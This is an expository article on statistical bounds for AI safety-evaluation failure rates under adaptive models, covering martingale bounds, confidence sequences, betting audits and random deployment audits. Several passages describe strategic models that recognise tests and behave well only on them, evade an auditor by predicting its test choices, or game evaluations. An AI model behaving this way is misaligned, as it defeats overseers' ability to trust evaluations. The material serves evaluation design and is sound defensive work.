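# Statistical guarantees for averaged safety-evaluation metrics when the model can adapt

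## What is averaged, and what a guarantee could cover

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a series of trials that test whether the model behaves unsafely when given requests or tasks, for example by helping with a weapon or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Developers run such evaluations before they release a model and usually publish the results as averages in a system card, the safety document that accompanies the release. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 has an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% (±0.29%) on requests that violate the company's usage policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains tables of such averages, one for each category of harm, and reports a success rate of 99.79%, up from 96.23%, against indirect prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in material the model reads).

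A statistical guarantee turns an average of this kind into a claim such as "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 2%". Textbook methods assume that the system being tested stays the same from one trial to the next, but a language model may change. Its developer may retrain it on the results, it may keep notes between sessions, and it may recognise that it is being tested. Which guarantees are still possible then depends on which failure rate the claim is about.

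### Rounds, scores and averages

Suppose the evaluation runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, an evaluator picks a test $x_t$, the model returns an output $y_t$, and a scorer assigns a number $s_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 marks unsafe behaviour. The scorer can be a human, a program or another model. Many scorers use only 0 and 1, and for these the average score is the share of failures. Subtracting the success rates above from 100% gives failure rates of 1.24% for Opus 4.1 and 0.21% for Astra on injections.

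An evaluator who tracks several harms gets a vector of scores in each round, with one coordinate per metric, and the average over the run is also a vector. Some coordinates can measure things other than harm, such as helpfulness. A model that refuses everything never helps with anything dangerous, but it also fails legitimate requests, which is why OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

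Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that changing the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling protocol changes the measured harm rate, even when the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will find more failures. Every guarantee discussed below therefore applies to failures as the scorer counts them, and a harmful output that the scorer misses counts as zero in the average.

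### Three quantities that a bound might concern

The observed failure rate is the plain average of the scores,

$$\bar s_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

Once the run is over, the evaluator knows the average exactly and needs no confidence level. A guarantee about the average only makes sense before the run, as an assurance that it will end up below some level.

The conditional failure rate is about chances rather than outcomes. Write $H_{t-1}$ for the history, meaning everything that happened before round $t$: tests, outputs, scores and any retraining. Let $p_t = \mathbb{E}[s_t \mid H_{t-1}]$ be the probability of failure in round $t$ given that history (or the expected score, if the scorer uses fractions). The conditional failure rate is the average of these,

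$$\bar p_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t .$$

Statisticians have studied this quantity for reasons unrelated to AI. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) calls it the "average conditional expectation" and treats it as what a sample mean estimates, without requiring the observations to be independent or to share a mean. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) does the same for observations between 0 and 1, assuming only that the conditional means exist. A bound on $\bar p_T$ can therefore hold even when rounds are dependent, as the next section explains.

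How informative such a bound is depends on what is still undetermined when a round begins. If the evaluator works through a fixed list of tests in a fixed order, and both the model and the scorer are deterministic, then each $p_t$ is 0 or 1 and the conditional failure rate equals the observed one. The bound still holds, but it adds no information. Choosing the tests at random makes it informative. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one average without deciding which of the two they mean, although the second needs wider error margins to account for the choice of questions.

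The deployment failure rate, $R$ for short, is the expected score over real use, where the inputs come from users and not from an evaluator. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes it as a mixture:

$$R = q\,\ell_1 + (1-q)\,\ell_0 .$$

Here $q$ is the share of real inputs that contain a trigger (a feature that switches the model to unsafe behaviour), $\ell_1$ is the expected score on those inputs and $\ell_0$ is the expected score on the rest. The trigger can be something ordinary, such as snow in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. A test can also overstate how often a model fails in use. OpenAI built its main benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production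 traffic".

The three failure rates can differ, as an invented example shows. A developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts, each drawn at random from a large pool. The chance of failure is 2% for each of the first 500 prompts. The developer then retrains the chatbot on its mistakes, and the chance falls to 0.4% for the last 500. The conditional failure rate is therefore 1.2%, or 12 expected failures. By luck only 9 occur, so the observed rate is 0.9%. After release, 5% of users' requests are in a language that was not in the pool. The chatbot fails on 20% of these requests and still fails on 0.4% of the others, so the deployment failure rate is 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.38%.

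The gap between 0.9% and 1.2% is due to chance, and a longer run would tend to shrink it. The gap between 1.2% and 1.38% comes from two systematic differences between the test and real use. Users meet only the retrained chatbot, which lowers their rate, but they also ask for things missing from the pool, which raises it by more. Testing another million prompts from the same pool would provide no information about the missing language.

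### Who adapts, and to what

A fixed model has the same weights throughout and carries nothing over between rounds, so a given prompt is as likely to produce a failure in round 900 as in round 1. An adaptive model is one whose behaviour may depend on the history (a fixed model is the simplest case, where it does not). This dependence can come from memory, such as a software agent's file of notes, or from retraining. The retraining need not be deliberate, since benchmark questions leak into training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme of July 2026 that, because of such leaks, tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

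A strategic model is an adaptive model that behaves as if it chose its outputs to influence the evaluator's decision. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) stress in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that their argument does not require the machine to have consciousness or desires. Their standard example is Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected an emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode, without needing to learn from earlier tests. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is therefore separate from dependence on the history, and a model with frozen weights and no memory can have it if the prompt contains signs of a test. The scores of such a model can satisfy every textbook assumption about the test run, and the mistake comes when someone applies them to real use.

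Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned, it would write vulnerable code on any task with a fixed, independent probability of 1%. If it passes 1,000 tests without a fault, the odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well on it, a clean run is equally likely from an aligned or a misaligned model, and the odds stay even.

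Evaluators adapt too. In Srivastava's terms, a passive evaluator draws independent samples from a fixed test distribution, while an adaptive evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. An evaluator who keeps adding tests until the average falls below a target, then stops, will report a result that makes the model look better than it is, even if the model is fixed. Evaluators can also adapt when they build a test set. For one of OpenAI's fixed sets of adversarial prompts, attacker models wrote prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the older models' lower scores on that set partly reflect where the prompts came from.

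### The classical case

Take the friendliest situation: a fixed model, tests that are independent random draws from one pool, and a number of rounds $T$ that the evaluator settled in advance. The standard tool is an inequality from 1963. Hoeffding, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted in 1994), limited the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its expected value. For scores between 0 and 1, with $\mu$ for the expected value of the average, the version needed here is

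$$P(\mu - \bar s_T \ge w) \le e^{-2Tw^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the risk of error that the evaluator will accept, and solve for $w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu < \bar s_T + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}} .$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) derives the same upper bound for checking a fine-tuned language model. At $T = 1{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound adds about 3.9 percentage points to the observed failure rate, so an observed rate of 1% supports the claim that the true rate is below 4.9%. This margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so reducing it to 1.2 points takes 10,000 tests, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million. For ten metrics' bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, an evaluator can allow each a tenth of the 5% error probability,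 which widens the margin to about 5.1 points at 1,000 tests.

The scorer's scale keeps the scores bounded. The inequality also requires independence, which is in doubt when many test items are variants of one another. Fixing $T$ prevents the evaluator from stopping when the results happen to look good. The tests need not be identical, since MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* allows each variable to have its own distribution. But $\mu$ is then an average over whatever the rounds contained, and it is the failure rate of a particular model on a particular pool only if both stay fixed. To read $\mu$ as the deployment failure rate $R$, the evaluator must also assume that the pool matches real use and that the model behaves there as it did under test, neither of which the formula can check.

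Hoeffding's bound is also loose when failures are rare, because it allows for the most variable scores possible. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes it for certifying AI systems to regulators, acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough but cannot pass. A tighter bound is available when a run contains no failures. If each test fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out every $p$ that makes this chance less than 5% leaves a maximum of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is very nearly $3/n$ because $\ln 20$ is about 3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials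 needed as 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The rule requires independent tests, as Hoeffding's inequality does, and a sample size that does not depend on the results. The failure rates need not be equal. If they differ between tests, the bound holds for their average, because for a given average a run with no failures is most likely when all the rates are equal. The rule applies only when no test fails, and one failure in 1,000 tests raises the exact 95% bound to about 0.47%. *R-BED* also requires the trials to come from the operating distribution, which is again the assumption that the tests represent deployment. Medicine has used the rule for drug side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero, a check that also applies to an automated scorer.

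A test run with no harmful answers also does little to distinguish between similar harm rates. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark), the odds that its harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are multiplied by only 0.77. Kaur's conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from tests include sample size, but also that the test inputs represent real use and that passing reflects a general property of the model rather than skill at those particular tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which covers certificates for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, says the main risk is that people will misuse these certificates as unconditional safety claims, because audits do not test the assumptions behind them.

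There are four competing views on how much of this still holds once the model can adapt. The first is that bounding the conditional failure rate of the observed run requires no assumption about the model. The second is that an overseer who acts in every round can steer the average vector into an acceptable region, provided the region meets the conditions of David Blackwell's 1956 theorem, whatever the model does. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) restates that theorem. Kovařík and colleagues argue that tests of a strategic model are informative about deployment only where the model cannot tell them from real use. Srivastava argues that behavioural tests alone cannot bound worst-case deployment risk, however well the evaluator chooses the queries.

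The value of these bounds depends on two disputed questions. The first is whether the tests are independent, since a thousand variations on ten prompts may provide little more evidence than the ten prompts alone. The second is whether bounding the average prevents serious harm, since a failure rate of 0.3% still means 3,000 failures in a million uses, and any one of them could be catastrophic.

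## Bounds on a test run that hold however the model behaves

A model's probability of failing a test can change during a run, because the model remembers earlier tests or because a developer retrains it. But if that probability is 2% when a round begins, whether the model fails that round is a matter of chance. Over a long run the lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancel, so the observed failure rate is close to the average of the probabilities, whatever made them change. This is the intuition for why a bound on the observed run needs no assumption about the model, and a short proof makes the argument exact.

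### The Azuma–Hoeffding bound

*On Refined Versions of the Azuma-Hoeffding Inequality with Applications in Information Theory* (Sason, 2011) credits Azuma with extending Hoeffding's inequality to martingales. A martingale is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, given everything so far. Each change is called a martingale difference.

Let $d_t = p_t - s_t$ be the probability of failure in round $t$ minus the score. If $p_t$ is 2%, then $d_t$ is 0.02 when the model passes and −0.98 when it fails. By definition, $p_t$ is the expected score given the history, so the expected value of $d_t$ given the history is zero, which makes $d_t$ a martingale difference. The sum of the $d_t$ over the run equals $T(\bar p_T - \bar s_T)$, so dividing an upper bound on the sum by $T$ gives a bound on how far the average conditional failure rate can exceed the observed rate.

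The proof works with the exponential of the sum. Given the history, $p_t$ is a known number and $d_t$ must lie between $p_t - 1$ and $p_t$, an interval of length 1. A result known as Hoeffding's lemma says that for any quantity with mean zero in such an interval, and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda d_t} \mid H_{t-1}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}.$$

Now take the last round on its own. By the time it begins, the history has already settled $d_1, \dots, d_{T-1}$, so

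$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \sum_{t \le T} d_t}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \sum_{t<T} d_t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda d_T} \mid H_{T-1}\right]\right] \le e^{\lambda^2/8}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \sum_{t<T} d_t}\right].$$

Repeating this for rounds $T-1$, $T-2$, and so on gives an upper bound of $e^{T\lambda^2/8}$. A bound on each factor's conditional expectation given the past is enough for this proof. The rounds don't have to be independent, which would let the expectation of the product split into a product of expectations.

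The last step is Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity reaches $c$ with probability at most its expected value divided by $c$. Applied here, it gives $P(\bar p_T - \bar s_T \ge w) \le e^{-\lambda T w + T\lambda^2/8}$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4w$, where

$$P(\bar p_T - \bar s_T \ge w) \le e^{-2Tw^2}.$$

This is Hoeffding's bound with $\bar p_T$ in place of $\mu$. At 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is still 3.9 percentage points.

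The width stays the same because the proof applies the lemma after the history is known. At that point, $d_t$ lies in an interval that may move from round to round but always has length 1. Sason states the inequality with limits on each difference that hold throughout the run. Before the run begins, $d_t$ could turn out to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and fixed limits that far apart would double the margin to 7.7 points.

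The proof assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the evaluator chose $T$ in advance, so the bound holds regardless of why $p_t$ takes the values it does. The model could have a memory, the developer could retrain it after every round, and the evaluator could choose each test based on earlier answers. The bound holds even for a strategic model that recognises tests and behaves well on them. Such a model has a low $p_t$ during the run, and the bound correctly reflects this.

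As in the classical case, the margin is wider than it needs to be when failures are rare. Sason shows that a limit on the variance of each difference, given the history, tightens the bound, but no one can guarantee such a limit in advance for a model that may change. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* removes the need for one by estimating the spread from the scores. It also notes that most earlier bounds of this type assume a mean that never changes, so an evaluator can't assume they hold for an adaptive model.

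### What the bound no longer estimates

Without the independence assumption, the bound applies to the run and not to the model. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) give an example in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, which they credit to Haghtalab's 2018 thesis. A point starts at 1/2, and random noise moves it by up to 1/4 in either direction. It scores 1 if it lands at or above 1/2 and 0 if below, so the first round is a fair coin toss. Every later point starts at 1/4 if the first noise was negative and at 3/4 if it was positive. The noise in each round is independent, but it is never large enough to carry a later point across 1/2, so every later score repeats the first.

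The average score over the run is therefore 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, so it stays 1/2 away from its expected value of 1/2 however many rounds there are. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound still holds. From the second round on, the conditional probability of failure equals the score, so the conditional and observed failure rates differ only by the first round's contribution of $1/(2T)$.

Something similar could happen with a software agent that keeps notes. It might comply with the first harmful request by chance, record that such requests are acceptable, and follow its notes from then on. An evaluator who watches 1,000 rounds would learn precisely how that run went, but a new run with the notes wiped could have the opposite result.

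The link between the observed average and its expected value breaks when later rounds depend on earlier outcomes. The rounds can still differ from one another without breaking it. For Haghtalab and colleagues, the problem arises when an adversary can choose each round's distribution after seeing the earlier draws.

If the evaluator draws each test at random from a pool, after the developer has finished retraining for that round, then the conditional failure rate $p_t$ is the current version's failure rate on the pool. The average of $p_t$ over the run is the average failure rate of the tested versions, like the 1.2% in the earlier chatbot example. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes the target of such methods as a moving parameter, the running average of the conditional means.

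The bound covers only the rounds run so far. A model could pass 1,000 rounds and then fail every later one without contradicting the bound. To say anything about the next round, an evaluator has to assume that the model stays the same or keep testing, ideally on inputs sampled from real use.

### Peeking, and how to allow for it

The bound above also requires the evaluator to fix the number of rounds in advance, but evaluators often look at the results as they come in. Ordinary significance tests do not allow for this. A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis, the null hypothesis, is true. Rejecting the hypothesis when the p-value is below 5% limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but only for one look at one sample size. Checking five separate batches of data would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeated checks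 of a growing data set share data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it never stops rising. As the sample grows, the gap between the sample average and its true value, measured in standard errors, eventually crosses any fixed threshold, so an evaluator who checks the p-value after every test and is prepared to continue indefinitely will reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

Ville's inequality repairs this. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and plays only games in which wealth is never expected to grow. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Expected wealth at the time of stopping is still at most 1, and the gambler holds at least 20 in every case of success, so success has a probability of at most 1 in 20. The general form, for non-negative wealth $M_t$ that starts at 1 and has no expected growth given the history, is

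$$P(M_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t) \le \delta .$$

Markov's inequality limits the chance of being above the threshold at one chosen time. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the chance of ever reaching the threshold, so the evaluator can check the result after every round.

The quantity from the Azuma–Hoeffding proof is wealth of this kind. Given the history, $\exp(\lambda\sum_{i\le t} d_i - t\lambda^2/8)$ has no expected growth. Ville's inequality then implies that, with 95% probability, in every round $t$ at once,

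$$\bar p_t < \bar s_t + \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda t} + \frac{\lambda}{8}.$$

A sequence of bounds that all hold at once like this is called a confidence sequence. The evaluator picks $\lambda$ before starting. With $\lambda = 0.155$, the margin at 1,000 rounds is the same 3.9 points as before, and the evaluator may now stop earlier or later for any reason. But the margin never falls below $\lambda/8$, or 1.9 points.

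*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* combines many such bounds, each tuned to a different stretch of the run, into one whose margin shrinks towards zero. This table shows 95% upper margins, in percentage points, for scores between 0 and 1. The last column uses the paper's simplest formula.

| Rounds | Number of rounds fixed in advance | Any stopping time, tuned to 1,000 rounds | Any stopping time, shrinking to zero |
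|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.24 | 21.29 | 19.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 6.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 0.65 |

The freedom to stop at any time therefore less than doubles the margin, at least with the shrinking bound. However, *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that methods built on Ville's inequality often lose substantial power (the chance of rejecting a false hypothesis) when the evaluator has a fixed maximum number of tests. An evaluator who will certainly run 1,000 tests and look at the results once has no reason to accept a wider margin or less power in exchange for that freedom.

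### One bet, worked through

An evaluator can test a claim about a rate by betting against it, instead of bounding the rate. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces this approach to early work by Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. The evaluator plays a game that would be fair or unfavorable to them if the claim were true, so their wealth measures the evidence against the claim. Statisticians call this wealth an e-process if, in every situation where the claim is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops.

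Suppose a regulator requires a model to pass at least 90% of tests, and an auditor suspects that the real figure is closer to 70%. A failure has probability 0.3 under the auditor's guess and 0.1 at the required pass rate, so each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3. Each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model passes exactly 90% of tests, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1. If it passes more, the expected multiplier is below 1, so the auditor cannot expect to profit from a model that meets the requirement.

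For a 5% error rate, the auditor rejects the claim when wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Three failures in a row are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Passes reduce wealth, but one failure offsets a little over four of them, so five failures are enough even with nine passes before the fifth. If the true pass rate is 70%, wealth takes about 20 tests on average to reach the threshold.

The choice of 70% affects how quickly the auditor can detect a problem, but not the error rate. A model that fails 15% of tests also violates the requirement, but the auditor's wealth would tend to shrink, because with this bet it tends to grow only when the failure rate is above roughly 19%. Low wealth therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. The auditor may just have made a poor bet, so approving a model requires a separate test.

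### Auditing by betting

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, build a full auditing procedure from bets like this one. They have in mind practitioners who check an AI system on 10 to 50 cases, choose the cases as they go along and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Because such auditors look for difficult cases, their results cannot estimate the system's average performance. The question becomes whether the system has a failure mode, which the authors define as a subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the population and on which the average score is below a threshold $q$. (Their scores run the other way, so higher is better.)

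They set up two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, meaning that every sufficiently large subgroup scores at least $q$. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that it scores below $q$. If the auditor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, the auditor concludes that the system is not robust.

The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will succeed, meaning that within a budget of $m$ rounds it will settle on subgroups that score below $q$ and stay there. If the test rejects this null, the system passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can have power above its error rate before round $m$, because a strategy that will find a failure mode in round $m$ and one that never will can have identical records up to that point. The auditor therefore waits until round $m$ to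 start a second bet, this time that the chosen subgroups do well. The two nulls can't both be true, so running both tests at 5% doesn't raise the overall error rate above 5%.

Passing an audit means little if the auditor is weak. It means more if the auditor is asymptotically consistent, which requires that whenever a failure mode exists, the average score on the subgroups the auditor selects converges to a value below $q$. In that case, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model's null is true, and passing certifies that the system has no failure mode. An auditor could meet this condition by sampling at random and fitting a model of where the system does badly, or by using algorithms for multi-armed bandits (problems of finding the best option by trial and error). With a finite budget, the result is weaker. The null of the test that starts at round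 $m$ is that every later choice is a failing subgroup, so rejecting it shows only that at least one of those choices was not.

The experiments compare four ways of placing the bets. The simplest uses a fixed guess, like the 70% above. A more flexible one estimates the score as the audit proceeds. The other two split the auditor's stake across possible starting times, in case the auditor needs a while to find the weak spot. All tests used a 5% error rate and considered only subgroups that make up at least 5% of the population.

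In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated whether a model answered them correctly. Accuracy in biology and physics always met the 85% threshold, while accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the worst setting, 60–77% in the mildest setting with a failure mode, and 92–96% in a setting without one. The researchers ran 100 audits per setting, each using up to 250 questions. The method that both estimated the score and split the stake detected failure modes most often. An auditor who knew in advance where the failure mode was could reject robustness after 15 to 25 questions. When there was no failure mode, there were no false detections, and every method passed the system at a high rate.

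Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan had little power to find the faults and often passed systems that had them. The authors point out that these results are mathematically correct, since the systems did pass those particular audits, but that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. This is the paper's most relevant finding for safety claims, because an evaluator's report would look much the same whether the auditor was strong or weak.

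A second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing or substance use, from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. Human experts had annotated all 2,268 combinations. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. Over 40 simulated audits of up to 400 cases, the same method again had the most power and needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor who already knew of a weak category. The adaptive auditor also learned to sample less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. A third experiment, with simulated errors on photographs of 200 bird species, showed similar trends. In the GPQA experiment, changing the budget $m$ from 40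 to 10 or 70 made little difference.

An auditor estimating the average over a whole pool can also choose prompts adaptively, provided each draw is random with known probabilities. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) corrects for uneven sampling by dividing each prompt's result by the ratio of its selection probability to its probability under uniform sampling. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the range of valid bets shrinks when some questions are very unlikely to be selected, so an auditor who rarely samples part of the pool can gather evidence only slowly.

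### When the model adapts as well

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor adapt in any way but assume the model does not adapt. They treat scores as independent and identically distributed given the prompt, so a prompt has the same chance of a good answer in round 200 as in round 1, regardless of what happened in between. Their experiments could not test what happens when this assumption fails, because the systems were simulations with fixed accuracies or stored outputs. *Optimal Labelling Designs* has a similar restriction. When a prompt comes up twice, the auditor reuses the first label, which is right only if the model would still give the same answer.

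Part of the procedure is still valid without this assumption. In the bet against a 90% pass rate, where $s_t$ is again 1 for a failure, the multiplier in each round is $1 + \lambda(s_t - 0.1)$ with $\lambda = 20/9$, which is 3 for a failure and 0.78 for a pass. If $p_t$ is the probability of failure given the history, the multiplier's expected value given that history is $1 + \lambda(p_t - 0.1)$, which is at most 1 whenever $p_t$ is at most 10%. So if $p_t$ never exceeds 10%, the auditor's chance of ever reaching 20 is still at most 5%, whether or not the model has a memory.

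If the auditor uses the same $\lambda$ throughout, the chance of ever rejecting while the average conditional failure rate so far, $\bar p_t$, is 10% or less is at most 5%. Dividing each multiplier by its expected value gives a fair game. The product of those expected values over $t$ rounds is at most $(1 + \lambda(\bar p_t - 0.1))^t$, because for a given average a product is largest when all its factors are equal. If $\bar p_t$ is at most 10%, this bound is at most 1, so the auditor's wealth is no greater than the wealth in the fair game, and Ville's inequality gives the 5% limit. An auditor who varies the stake can bet heavily in the rounds where failure is likely and build up wealth even if the average is below 10%, so a rejection then shows only that the failure probability exceeded 10% in at least one round.

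The rule of three holds in the same way for the conditional failure rate of an adaptive model, even if the evaluator watches the results as they arrive. To test the opposite claim, that the conditional failure rate is at least 10%, the evaluator bets everything on a pass in every round. Each pass multiplies wealth by 1/0.9, and a single failure reduces it to zero. Wealth first exceeds 20 after 29 passes, the same number of clean trials that *R-BED* requires for a 10% bound under independence.

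All of these bounds describe the versions of the model that the auditor tested, on the cases the auditor chose. If the developer repairs the model after each failure, wealth can reach 20 by the time the fault is gone.

The certificate of robustness fails if the model can adapt, because asymptotic consistency requires the failure mode to stay fixed while the auditor closes in on it. Suppose users' requests fall into two equally common groups, and a strategic model can predict from the history which group the auditor will test next. It behaves well on that group and badly on the other. Half of all requests get bad answers in every round, but the auditor never sees one, so the model passes the audit whatever the budget. If the auditor instead tosses a coin to choose the group, after the model has committed to its behaviour for the round, about half the tests land on the bad group and the auditor's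 bets soon succeed. The coin helps only as long as the model cannot tell the auditor's requests from those of ordinary users.

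## Random audits of the model in use

An auditor can avoid this problem by scoring a random sample of the model's answers to real users instead of sending requests. The developer records every answer, and a secret coin toss then decides whether the auditor will score it. The model cannot behave well only on the audited answers, because the toss happens after it has answered. Since the requests come from real users, the auditor also no longer has to assume that a pool of test prompts resembles real use.

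That assumption can fail badly. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies predictive models that pick the most promising candidate from a pool so that researchers can skip the experiment. Two of these models had similar failure rates on the general data, 24.7% and 25.2%. In use, only the candidates they picked mattered, and on those one model never failed and the other failed every time. The paper concludes that an audit must sample from the deployment workflow, not from the general data.

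### Why the estimate is unbiased

Suppose the model gives $N$ answers, and let $s_t$ be the score that answer $t$ would get if the auditor looked at it. The failure rate of the whole stream is the average of these scores, $\bar s_N$, which the auditor has to estimate because most answers go unscored. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the coin selects answer $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be the audit rate, which is the probability that $c_t = 1$. The estimate is

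$$\hat s_N = \frac{1}{aN}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t s_t .$$

At an audit rate of 1%, each failure that the auditor finds counts as 100 failures.

The estimate $\hat s_N$ is right on average. Once the model has given answer $t$, the score $s_t$ is settled before the coin toss. The coin is independent of everything so far, so the expected value of $c_t s_t / a$ given the history is $s_t$. The error from this round, $(c_t/a - 1)\,s_t$, therefore has an expected value of zero given the history, which makes it a martingale difference. Adding up these errors and dividing by $N$ gives $\hat s_N - \bar s_N$, so its expected value is also zero.

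The model may use the results of all earlier tosses to decide how to behave. This can change $s_t$, but it cannot change the next toss, so the expected error is still zero. For example, suppose a model gives only bad answers until the auditor catches one, and only good answers after that. At an audit rate of 1%, the auditor finds exactly one failure (if the stream is long enough) and estimates that there were 100. The true number varies between streams, but its average is also 100.

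The same example shows that an unbiased estimate can still be far off. The chance that the audit misses all of the first 300 failures is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, and the auditor would then estimate 100 failures when there were more than 300. This calculation also gives a version of the rule of three for audits. If a 1% audit finds no failures, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that there were fewer than 300, however many answers the model gave.

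### A million answers

Suppose the model gives a million answers, the auditor scores about 1% of them, and 100 of those are failures. The estimated failure rate is 100 / (0.01 × 1,000,000), or 1%, which corresponds to about 10,000 failures in total.

Given the history, each round's error has variance $s_t^2(1-a)/a$, which is 0 for a good answer and 99 for a failure. The errors are martingale differences, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add up even when the model adapts. With about 10,000 failures, the total variance is about 990,000. The standard error is the square root of that, about 995 failures, or about 0.1 percentage points in a million answers.

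An upper bound that holds against an adaptive model needs a little more room than the standard error suggests, because the model could change its behaviour at a moment when the auditor has been unlucky. The exponential argument behind the earlier bounds works here too. If $k$ is the number of failures the auditor has found, and the auditor chose $\lambda > 0$ in advance, then with 95% probability

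$$\bar s_N < \frac{\lambda k + \ln 20}{aN\,(1-e^{-\lambda})}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.24$ and $k = 100$, the bound is 1.27%. Its margin of 0.27 points is much smaller than the 1.2 points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 tests, because this bound uses the fact that failures are rare. The bound also holds at every point in the stream at once, by Ville's inequality.

The audit rate affects how precise the estimate is, but any rate above zero keeps it unbiased. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for teams that release changes to a language-model system based on evaluations and then audit some of the releases. A higher rate mainly gives faster results. In the paper's simulation of a system that starts to game the evaluations, auditing 40% of releases detected the gaming in 96% of runs, while a cheaper monitor that used A/B test results detected it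 in 1.7%.

### Many metrics at once

A developer will usually want several failure rates, such as one for each type of harm or each language. The same audited answers can be used to estimate all of them, but the margins of error must be wider if the auditor will focus on whichever rate looks worst. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) simulated an analyst who tracked a classifier's error rates on several slices of data and always inspected the worst-looking slice. With ten or more slices, margins designed for a single rate at a fixed time contained the true rate in at most 0.6% of cases.

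If the auditor splits the 5% error probability equally among 1,000 metrics, the upper bound for a metric with 100 audited failures rises from 1.27% to about 1.5%.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies the general problem as a game. In each round, an adversary submits an item, and a sampler decides at random whether to keep it. The adversary sees the current sample before choosing the next item. A property is any set of items, such as all answers that contain false medical advice. The sampler wins if, for every property in a given family, the share of sampled items with that property is within $\epsilon$ of the share among all submitted items.

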